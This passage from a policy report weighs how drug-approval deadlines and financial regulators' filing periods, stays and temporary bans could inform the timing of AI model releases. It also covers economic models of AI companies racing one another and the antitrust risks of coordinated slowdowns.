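An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline as for other drugs. If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10 per cent of these drugs would be. But safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise. With the same 2 per cent baseline, the confidence interval would run from 2.6 to 36 per cent.

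The FDA disputed the data. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, also denied that a deadline could force an approval, telling reporters that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready". CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the researchers rechecked their statistics and told the FDA that they stood by the findings. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published another analysis that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

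Neither study could assign drugs to deadlines at random, so drugs with hidden problems might have been approved near the deadline because their applications were confusing and took longer to review. That explanation isn't fully satisfying, because such drugs should also be common among those approved after the deadline, which were in the comparison group. Research on review speed in general is more divided. In 2008 the economist Mary Olson found more reports of serious reactions for drugs with faster reviews, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such link.

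Carpenter and his colleagues wanted the FDA to rely more on extra staff and less on deadlines. Their evidence is a warning for any AI law that sets officials a deadline for deciding. The pressure would be worse under the blueprint that lets a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, because a drug isn't approved automatically when the FDA is late. A fixed waiting period doesn't create this problem if no official has to reach a verdict by the end of it.

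### Lives lost to delay

The case against slow approval is older than PDUFA. After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that British patients usually got new medicines before Americans did, a delay he called the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from this than they gained by avoiding ineffective ones.

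One of Wardell's examples shows how hard such losses are to count. He argued that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under PDUFA saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. They called this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to PDUFA and assumes that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Subtracting it from the lowest estimate of the benefit still leaves a gain of about 84,000 years.

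The bound is less extreme than it looks, because it relies on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies, and most adverse reactions go unreported. The most important case is the painkiller Vioxx, sold from May 1999 to September 2004. David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 per cent of cases were fatal, the rate Graham's team used, and each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, the lower estimate implies about 627,000 years of life lost. That is twice the largest gain Philipson and colleagues found from all the faster reviews together.

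Not all of that loss was due to speed, since a slower review might also have missed the danger. If the FDA had approved Vioxx a year later and the maker had still withdrawn it on the same date, the delay would have saved about 117,000 years of life, assuming the harm was spread evenly over the drug's time on sale. That is nearly as much as the low estimate of PDUFA's total gain. If the withdrawal had also come a year later, the delay would have saved little or nothing. Whether faster review saves or loses years of life overall can therefore depend on one widely used drug and on how soon somebody notices the problem. An estimate of the losses from delaying AI releases would be just as sensitive to a single rare disaster, with much less data to go on.

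### Two years without advertisements

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, proposed slowing the uptake of new drugs without delaying their approval. Its report *The Future of Drug Safety* recommended labelling every new drug for two years with a special symbol modelled on the black triangle that Britain used for medicines under close monitoring. During that time the FDA would restrict consumer advertising, and it could shorten or lengthen the period for a particular drug.

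A delay on advertising would still have let doctors prescribe the drug from the first day, so patients who badly needed it would not have had to wait. It would mainly have delayed use by people who saw an advertisement and asked for the new product when an older one would have been enough. Vioxx is a good example, because its maker advertised it heavily to people who could have taken other painkillers.

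Congress considered a moratorium on advertising in 2007 but dropped it, partly over concerns about free speech. It gave the FDA power to review television advertisements in advance and to fine companies for misleading ones. Some companies had already acted on their own, including Bristol-Myers Squibb, which announced in 2005 that it would wait a year before advertising new drugs to consumers. In 2011, the Congressional Budget Office studied a two-year ban and expected companies to replace some of the lost advertising with more promotion to doctors.

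A comparable rule for AI would let a developer release a model but not make it the default for everyone until a set period had passed. During that period, people who wanted the new model could select it, while a school or an office would keep the old one. This would slow adoption among the users least likely to have prepared for the change, but it would not slow fraudsters, who could select the new model immediately.

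### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that developers might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes their proposal and cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent supported FDA-style pre-approval of certain AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for regulating the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* made the case to a wider audience. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued that approval deserved serious consideration, but recommended seven steps to pursue before applying it to frontier models.

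Carpenter, whose research had exposed the problems with deadlines, was more hesitant. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms with confidence, and harm can spread from one user to others. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might remove some of these obstacles.

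On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that future models should reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported. A draft White House order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. The final version in June cut this to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) recounts that the White House adviser David Sacks then assured critics that the order was not an "FDA for AI".

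The comparison is weakest on what a company can do while it waits for approval. A company may give an unapproved drug to trial participants and, in some circumstances under *21 CFR 312*, to other patients for treatment, but it may not market the drug. If the FDA lets the company charge for it, the price can generally cover only certain costs. Approval is therefore worth a great deal, and companies will spend years gathering evidence to get it. A drug awaiting approval cannot help design its successor, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own research from the first day. To make approval equally valuable to AI developers, a law would have to cover internal use as well as sales.

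Delay also affects the two industries differently. A good drug is as useful after a year's review as before it, and American patent law can restore up to five years of the protection that a company loses to testing and review. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a standard review of 12 months from receipt would leave publicly available models 14 points behind those in the laboratory, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. It also argues that officials are blamed for a harmful drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for a good one. An AI agency would probably have the same bias towards caution, though the FDA's priority reviews suggest that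 a regulator with enough staff can finish a review in months.

Recall works better for a model in an app than for a drug. After Vioxx's maker withdrew the drug, patients still had tablets at home, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours. Approval before release matters more for downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them.

Libertarian critics disagree with supporters of approval about whether it would make decisions fairer. The Cato Institute (2026) warned in July that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies the government disliked. But it also contrasted the FDA's established process, which requires technical grounds tied to specific risks, with the White House's improvised treatment of frontier models.

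A drug trial tests a clearly defined question, and this is the hardest feature to copy for AI. Researchers name the disease, the dose and the main outcome in advance, such as the share of patients who survive five years, and the FDA approves the drug for that use. A general-purpose model has no single use or outcome. Where AI does have a defined purpose, the FDA's method already works reasonably well. *Certified Safe* notes that the agency had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, so the maker of a scan-reading program doesn't need a new review for each one.

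The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* recommends FDA-style rules mainly for particular applications. For the general-purpose models those applications are built on, it expresses doubt that testing could identify all the possible harms in advance, and suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks to a whole system, may be a more useful guide.

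## Financial products: filing periods, stays and temporary bans

If a financial regulator does not act in time, the product often goes on sale or stays on sale, whereas a drug stays off the market when its regulator misses a deadline. These time limits apply to each financial product separately, so they do not cap how many products a firm may launch.

### Listing by the next business day

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. An American exchange that wants to offer a new one must notify the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) by the opening of the business day before trading starts, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*, the exchange certifies that the contract complies with the law, explains why, and posts the filing on its website.

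The CFTC can stay the listing only while it pursues a case for false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners cannot delegate that decision to staff. An exchange can also ask for approval in advance, and the product is approved by default if the CFTC doesn't respond within 45 days, or 90 days for a novel or complex product. The CFTC noted in the Federal Register (2024) that exchanges typically choose to certify instead.

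Before 2000, every new futures contract needed the CFTC's approval. The exchange had to show that people could be expected to use the contract "on more than an occasional basis" to price goods or to hedge (reduce a risk they already face). Congress abolished both the approval requirement and this "economic purpose" test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

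In 2017 three exchanges used certification to introduce bitcoin derivatives. They filed on Friday 1 December, and trading in bitcoin futures began at Cboe on 10 December and at the larger CME on 18 December, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Bitcoin's Future* (2017). Most of the negotiation with the CFTC took place before the filing. Pryor Cashman's *FinTech Monitor* describes weeks of talks in which the exchanges agreed to change how the contracts would settle and to share information with bitcoin trading platforms. CME was also expected to require a deposit of 35 per cent, which would cover a trader's losses unless the price moved by more than that. The CFTC therefore had considerable influence, but exercised it in private talks with no deadline and no public comment, much as the White House did with GPT-5.6.

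LexBlog reported that the Futures Industry Association complained that a one-day process was ill-suited to such a novel product. The association's members include clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades and feared they would bear most of the losses if the market collapsed. Bitcoin peaked near $20,000 on the weekend CME trading began and had lost about two-thirds of its value by early February. No clearing firm failed as a result, though the market was still small. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco later argued that the futures had helped end the boom by letting pessimists bet against bitcoin. If they are right, a longer wait would also have delayed a useful correction.

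### Ninety days to object to an event contract

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a specified event happens, such as a team winning a match, and nothing if it doesn't. Exchanges listed an average of five new ones a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the 2025 rate, the CFTC would have nearly 400 reviews under way at any time if it gave each contract a 90-day review.

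Since 2010 the CFTC has been able to bar event contracts that involve crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the agency's 2011 rule contradicts itself. One paragraph flatly forbids such contracts, while another says only that the CFTC "may" review them for 90 days.

The reviews had mixed results. In one that began in 2020, the exchange withdrew its American football contracts before the commissioners voted. In January 2025 another exchange refused to suspend trading in its sports contracts during the review, and the CFTC took no action to bar them. In 2023 the CFTC blocked the exchange Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, but a federal court overturned the decision a year later. The review had a 90-day limit, but the dispute kept the contracts off the market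 for much longer.

In early December 2026 the CFTC approved a new timetable for reviewing certain event contracts. The agency must open any review within 10 days of listing and send the exchange its concerns in writing by day 15. The exchange may reply by day 30, and again by day 70 if staff have recommended a decision. The commissioners have until day 90 to issue an order. If they don't, the contract may stay on the market, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*. Only the exchange can request or agree to an extension.

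At the 2025 rate, the CFTC would receive about 44 new contracts in any 10-day period and would have to decide which to review before their problems had much time to appear. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argued that the proposed version of the rule would turn a failure to review into approval and could make it harder for later commissioners to change course. The CFTC argued in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that its role should be limited because exchanges must already certify that their contracts meet every other requirement, including that they are not readily susceptible to manipulation.

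The CFTC can still act outside this timetable if it believes a certification is false. In October it opened a false-certification case against the exchange ProphetX over two contracts on "scorigami", a final score that has never occurred before in a National Football League game. It stayed both contracts while the case continued (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Stays ProphetX Scorigami and Novig Micro Contracts*).

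### A bitcoin fund's 240 days

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has longer to decide, but it also has deadlines. When an exchange needs to change its rules to list a new kind of fund, the SEC publishes the proposal and then has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings. It can extend this to 90 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with a further extension. If it misses the final deadline, the law treats the change as approved.

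The ARK 21Shares Bitcoin ETF, a fund that holds bitcoin and trades like a share, went through every stage. Its exchange, Cboe, filed the proposal on 25 April 2023.

| Date | What the SEC did | Next deadline | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | Published the proposal | 29 June 2023 | 45 |
| June 2023 | Extended its deadline | 13 August 2023 | 90 |
| 11 August 2023 | Opened formal proceedings | 11 November 2023 | 180 |
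| 26 September 2023 | Extended its deadline again | 10 January 2024 | 240 |
| 10 January 2024 | Approved the fund | – | – |

The SEC used all 240 days. It had already rejected applications for the same fund in March 2022 and January 2023, so the whole process took two and a half years despite a firm deadline on each application.

A court ruling did more than the deadlines to change the result. In August 2023, in a case brought by the asset manager Grayscale, a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had acted arbitrarily by rejecting a fund that held bitcoin while approving similar funds that held bitcoin futures. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, this effectively compelled the SEC to approve funds holding bitcoin and ether in 2024. The deadlines still mattered because they forced the SEC, which could otherwise have delayed indefinitely, to issue a written refusal that judges could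 examine.

On 17 September 2025 the SEC approved generic listing standards for funds that hold commodities, including crypto. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Approves Generic Listing Standards for Commodity-Based ETPs*, an exchange can now list a fund that meets the standards without asking the SEC to approve a separate rule change. The fund must still register its shares with the SEC. Reuters reported that the longest wait from filing to launch would fall from 240 days or more to 75.

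One way for a fund to qualify is for futures on the same commodity to have traded on a regulated exchange for at least six months. This creates a minimum wait between two related products. An exchange can certify futures on a new cryptocurrency and list them almost at once, and a fund holding that cryptocurrency can follow six months later. In the meantime, the exchange and the CFTC can watch for manipulation in the futures market. The wait applies to each commodity, not each company, so one firm could launch ten funds on the same day if all ten commodities had qualified.

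A comparable AI rule might let a developer sell a model to ordinary customers only after businesses had used it under close monitoring for a fixed period. Once the standards were in place, officials would not need to approve each model. But a frontier model differs from its predecessor much more than a new fund holding a familiar kind of asset differs from earlier funds, so the monitoring would have to be more thorough.

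### Three-month bans in Europe

European regulators can intervene after a product has gone on sale. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gained the power to restrict or ban a financial product for three months at a time. It first used this power on two kinds of bet popular with amateur traders, binary options and contracts for difference (CFDs). A binary option pays a fixed sum if a price passes a certain level and nothing otherwise. A CFD pays the change in an asset's price without the customer owning the asset.

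Brokers let CFD customers use leverage to take positions many times larger than their deposits. Some brokers offered leverage of 500 to 1, at which a price move of 0.2 per cent against the customer wipes out the deposit. According to ESMA, national regulators found that 74 to 89 per cent of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs. RPC's *ESMA cracks down on the sale of binary options and CFDs* reported that average losses ranged from €1,600 to €29,000.

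ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail customers from 2 July 2018. From 1 August it capped their CFD leverage at ratios ranging from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. Brokers also had to close a customer's positions when the account's funds fell to half the required deposit, and customers could no longer lose more than the account held. ESMA renewed both measures three times and let them expire after a year. By then, nearly all national regulators had adopted permanent rules.

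ESMA (2020) later compared the months under the CFD measures with the same months a year earlier. Customers had fewer accounts, traded less and paid much less in costs. Brokers closed positions automatically less often, and fewer accounts fell below zero, but the share of profitable accounts stayed roughly the same. The limits seem to have reduced the damage from losses without making customers better at trading. The comparison has no control group, and a fall in crypto prices after the 2017 boom probably accounts for some of the drop in trading.

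The repeated reviews let ESMA correct its rules. At the first review, it exempted a small group of binary options that ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and left the provider with no stake in the customer's loss. It also shortened a risk warning that was too long for some advertising platforms. ESMA might have corrected a permanent ban too, but it would not have had to review one after three months.

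Brokers complained that three-month measures were too short to plan around. ESMA must now review a measure at least every six months, and after two renewals it can extend the measure for a year at a time. The power is also slower to take effect than its short duration suggests. ESMA announced the measures on 27 March 2018, and the first took effect more than three months later, a delay longer than the initial ban.

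Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a similar power with a different time limit. It can impose temporary rules for up to 12 months without its usual public consultation, but it can't simply renew them. In January 2020 it banned firms from mass-marketing speculative mini-bonds, which are high-risk loans to companies. Ordinary savers had often mistaken these bonds for safe investments. The FCA consulted during the year and made the ban permanent when the temporary rules ended. Because of the limit on renewal, the FCA has to justify a lasting rule in public, but consumers lose protection if that rule isn't ready when the temporary one expires.

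### Posner and Weyl's approval test

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a much stricter system in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). A government agency would have to approve each new financial product before anyone could sell it. The agency would reject any product that people were likely to use more for gambling than for insurance.

Posner and Weyl distinguish trades that reduce risk from trades that add it. A farmer fears that wheat prices will fall and a miller fears that they will rise, so a contract that fixes the price makes both safer. Two strangers who bet $1,000 on next month's interest rate take on a risk that neither had before, because one of them will lose $1,000 to the other. Both expect to win, but the bet creates no new wealth to compensate them for the added risk. Posner and Weyl compare this with the rule against insuring a stranger's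 life, which Parliament introduced in 1774 partly to stop people from using such policies to gamble.

Posner and Weyl's proposal would bring back a tougher version of the CFTC's economic purpose test. The old test required only that people use a contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally, so a contract used mainly for gambling could pass. Most sports contracts would probably fail the new test, because few people trade them to hedge a business risk, as the owner of a hotel near the stadium might. Sports contracts reportedly account for more than 85 per cent of trading on Kalshi.

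One objection is that insurance needs speculators. An airline that wants to fix its fuel price may not find an oil producer willing to take the other side of the trade that day, but it can usually find a speculator who will. Posner and Weyl's test allows some speculation, but the agency would have to predict the mix of insurance and speculation before anyone had traded. The CFTC makes a different objection in its 2026 proposal, that speculative markets produce useful forecasts even if nobody hedges with them. This is a reasonable defence of markets on inflation or elections, but a weak one for most bets on football matches.

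Critics of approval also expect firms to evade it by repackaging a rejected product or selling it from abroad. The agency might be as overcautious as critics say the FDA is, and established firms would learn to use the process against newcomers. The most serious problem may be that some dangers appear only at scale. Before 2008, many securities backed by American mortgages looked useful individually, but they became dangerous when banks across the world held them and borrowed heavily to buy more. An agency examining each security on its own could easily have approved them all.

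An AI agency would face the same problem with a model that behaves well alone but badly in large groups of agents. It would also struggle to apply a test of usefulness to a model with no single use. The AI bills before Congress in early December focus on whether a model is dangerous. That is still hard to judge, but officials wouldn't have to forecast every use and decide whether the good ones outweigh the bad.

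### When the regulator does nothing

| Financial rule | Who must act | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| New futures contract certified by the exchange | The CFTC, if it has grounds for a stay | Trading starts or continues |
| Event contract under review | The CFTC, by day 90 | The contract may stay listed |
| Exchange rule change for a new fund | The SEC, by day 240 at the latest | The change takes effect |
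| EU temporary ban | ESMA, which must renew the measure | The ban ends |
| UK temporary ban | The FCA, which must make permanent rules within 12 months | The ban ends |

In each case, the seller benefits if the regulator does nothing. This protects firms from officials who would rather delay than decide, but it also gives firms a reason to overload a regulator that is short of staff. A company that files fifty complicated products at once may get some of them through unexamined, whereas under a rule that requires approval it would only make itself wait longer. Charging filing fees, as the FDA does, and starting the review period only when a filing is complete would reduce the problem.

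Several crypto fund managers relied on such a default during the American government shutdown of 2025. A company's registration of new shares normally takes effect automatically after 20 days unless the company asks for a delay, which companies usually do so that SEC staff can finish their review. With most of those staff sent home in October, the managers left out the request. Funds holding the cryptocurrencies Solana, Litecoin and Hedera began trading on 28 October, while the agency was still largely closed.

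Default approval is easier to accept for a product that the seller can withdraw later, such as a futures contract or a hosted model, than for downloadable weights. A law could therefore let a developer release a hosted model if the regulator has not objected by the deadline, but require explicit approval before anyone publishes weights. Even for hosted models, default approval is risky if a few days of access would be enough for a serious cyberattack.

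The burden of proof matters independently of the deadline. An AI law could let developers release models on their own certification, as futures exchanges do when they list contracts, and impose heavy penalties for false statements. That would be much faster than licensing, but the penalties would come too late if the harm was catastrophic.

### Queues and substitutes

When each filing has its own deadline, the first firm to file can gain an advantage. In August 2021 the fund manager ProShares applied to sell a fund based on bitcoin futures, under a rule that lets such a filing take effect automatically after 75 days. The fund opened on 19 October, three days before the next one. It attracted more than $1 billion in two days, and later rivals never caught up with it.

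In January 2024, the SEC prevented firms from gaining a lead by filing early. Its deadline for deciding on ARK's bitcoin fund came first, but it approved 11 bitcoin funds on the same day, including BlackRock's, whose exchange had filed about two months after ARK's. BlackRock's fund became the largest. The firms that had filed first waited longer than they otherwise might have. An early lead doesn't always last, though. Cboe launched its bitcoin futures eight days before CME but stopped listing new contracts in 2019.

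European brokers and their customers found several ways around ESMA's limits. More customers asked to be classed as professionals, who could still use higher leverage, and some brokers encouraged this. Some European firms referred customers to companies outside the EU. Other customers moved to turbo certificates, another leveraged product that the limits did not cover. ESMA knew about these routes but did not publish an estimate of how much trading had moved, so the fall in CFD trading overstates the fall in risky trading by an unknown amount.

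AI developers could avoid a release hold in similar ways. If the hold covered only consumers, a developer might sell the model to anyone who opened a business account. It might also offer the model as a "research preview", or build it into a product with another name. ESMA tried to prevent relabelling by defining products by what they did rather than by what brokers called them. A frontier model would be harder to define this way than a binary option, whose payoff can be described in a sentence.

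## Effects on competition between companies and with China

A company that holds back a model on its own bears all the lost sales, while everyone shares any safety benefit. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going.

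### What one company achieves by waiting

Gan (2026) estimates the effect of one company's restraint in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three equal companies race to build AI that outperforms top experts. Each gains by building it first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. At full speed, each spends half its compute on capability research, and Gan again assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if one company, or all three, cut that research.

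| Compute left for capability research | Rivals' share if only one company cuts | Chance of catastrophe if one cuts | Chance if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In Gan's model, a company that almost stops its research leads its rivals to slow down somewhat, but this achieves only about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a rule for all three companies would bring. Gan assumes a risk of 75 per cent, which is high compared with the medians of 5 to 10 per cent he notes from surveys of AI researchers. Below about 12 per cent, his equations can no longer explain why companies would race as fast as he assumes.

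Gan thinks the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September would not slow this race. Its six signatories promised safety controls and audits, but each can still set its own pace.

Falling behind may also make a company less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Unlike companies, the participants didn't answer to a board or a regulator, but the result suggests that a company that waits while its competitors don't might later cut corners on safety to catch up.

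### A race between two releases

Qi models two identical companies that start work at the same time and each choose when to release one AI model. Quality q rises with development time t, quickly at first and then more slowly, as q = 1 − e^(−t). The harm a released model does to society is (1 − q)², which falls as quality rises and would be zero for a perfect model. The company that releases first gets 70 per cent of the market. Profit is quality times market share, discounted at 10 per cent per unit of time.

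A company without a rival would release at t = 2.4, when further improvement is no longer worth the wait. With a rival, each company wants to go slightly earlier than the other, and the release date moves forward until going first is no better than going second. The second company can take its time and release a good model at 2.4, but only to the remaining 30 per cent of the market. The two options are equally profitable when

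0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × 0.91,

which gives t = 0.38.

| | Release date | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| One company without a rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| Best date for society | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

Competition between companies causes nearly all the harm from releasing models too early. A company without a rival releases almost as late as society would want, even though it ignores the harm to society, because customers also want a finished product.

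The result depends heavily on the reward for being first. If the first company got 55 per cent of the market instead of 70, the race would end at 1.05. If there were three companies and the first still got 70 per cent, it would end at 0.17. The real reward is uncertain, but the best public AI model has recently stayed the best for a median of about seven weeks, which suggests that being first doesn't secure customers for long.

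Qi claims that a mandatory delay makes models worse. The delay is a waiting period after a company announces that its model is finished, during which it may not change the model. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier by the length of the wait, so the public would get a less developed model on the same date as without the delay.

The equations in the paper's appendix don't support this. A wait reduces the profits from going first and going second by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is more profitable. Companies would still announce at 0.38, and the public would get the same model later.

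If companies may keep improving the AI model during the wait, only a long delay would raise quality, although Qi expects the delay to raise it without that limit. Announcing would have no downside for companies in this case, so they would announce early, and a wait shorter than 0.38 would change nothing. A wait of 2.64 from the start of development would be best for society. Qi recommends regulating quality instead of timing, but in this economic model quality depends only on time, so a minimum quality standard is equivalent to a minimum development time.

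A developer can keep working on its next model between releases, so the interval is more like a minimum development time than a pause in work. Qi's objection to delays therefore doesn't apply to a release calendar.

### Speed against safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how companies divide money and staff between speed and safety. Devoting more to speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, but leaves less for making the system safer. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

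When more than a certain number of companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects AGI to do the company more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a disaster that a rival caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk of disaster when few companies are racing and increase it when many are. Restricting resources can therefore increase that risk in a concentrated industry.

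Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one company convincingly commits to restraint, its rivals should slow down in response, and everyone may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may want common rules out of self-interest, because these would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

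Release dates suit a commitment between companies because rivals can see whether a company keeps to them, but can't see how it divides its staff between speed and safety.

Neither model can show whether six months between releases is better than three. Qi's units of time don't correspond to months, and each company releases only once. Qi also assumes that a better AI model is safer. This is reasonable when the risk is a chatbot giving wrong medical advice, but not when the risk is a model getting better at breaking into computers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a single prize for reaching AGI, while real companies earn money from every release.

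*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may delay its own product to learn from a rival's mistakes. A common interval between releases would do little good if companies were already waiting for one another.

### Who gains from a common interval

Requiring all companies to wait the same minimum time between releases would reduce the leading company's advantage. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B in the laboratory. If both release a model every month, A always has the better public model. If each may release only once every six months, and B's date falls three months after A's, B's new model will be one month more advanced than A's last release and will stay the best available until A releases again. B would then have the best public model for half of every year while remaining two months behind in the laboratory.

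If both companies had to release on the same day, company A would keep its advantage all year. Leading companies therefore have reason to prefer shared release windows, while followers have reason to prefer staggered ones.

A minimum interval between a developer's releases wouldn't delay a new company's first model, but it would stop the company from quickly releasing an improved version. Under a six-month rule, DeepSeek would have had to delay R1 from January 2025 until late June, because it had released V3 in December 2024. Legislators would also have to treat companies under common ownership as one developer, or a large company could avoid the wait by setting up a new subsidiary for each release.

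Holds and reviews before release are harder on newcomers than on established companies. During a six-month hold, an established company still earns money from its older models. A start-up that spends $15 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need another $90 million from investors. Compliance costs also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and record-keeping cost $10 million a year, they take 2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The Civitas Institute has published a similar warning that regulation can protect incumbents from competition as effectively as mergers do.

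Legislators could exempt small developers by applying the rule only above a certain capability. A fixed threshold would exempt them only briefly. A developer ten points below it on Epoch AI's index, improving at the current 14 points a year, would cross it in under nine months. To make the exemption last, legislators could tie the threshold to the frontier. If the rule covered only models within five points of the best public model, developers more than about four months behind could release whenever they liked.

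A moving threshold suits a pace rule, because the rule is meant to slow the frontier. It would be a mistake to use one for safety tests, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when another company builds a better one.

### Agreements between rivals

American antitrust law makes a voluntary release calendar like Harvey's risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as automatically illegal, whatever their purpose. An agreement to delay model releases could count as a limit on output.

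Felstead applies this to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, without any agreement | Little |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable; a court could find it illegal without weighing the benefits |
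| Each company hires the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails | Uncertain; an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies' defence |
| A law requires the pause | None |

Anthropic's 14-day trial belongs in the first row and Harvey's calendar in the second.

Safety is a weak antitrust defence for a private agreement between competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case may prevent courts from excusing an AI slowdown on safety grounds.

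Companies that agree to slow down together risk being sued. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that this agreement reduced the value of the subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. An agreement will be hard to prove, because executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything.

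Government support could give companies varying degrees of antitrust protection. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Informal encouragement gives even less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Only Congress could grant a full exemption, or remove the problem by setting the interval between releases by law.

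Companies also lack general guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists among the reasons the guidelines' outdated methods and their failure to deal with technologies such as AI. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, according to the Mercatus Center.

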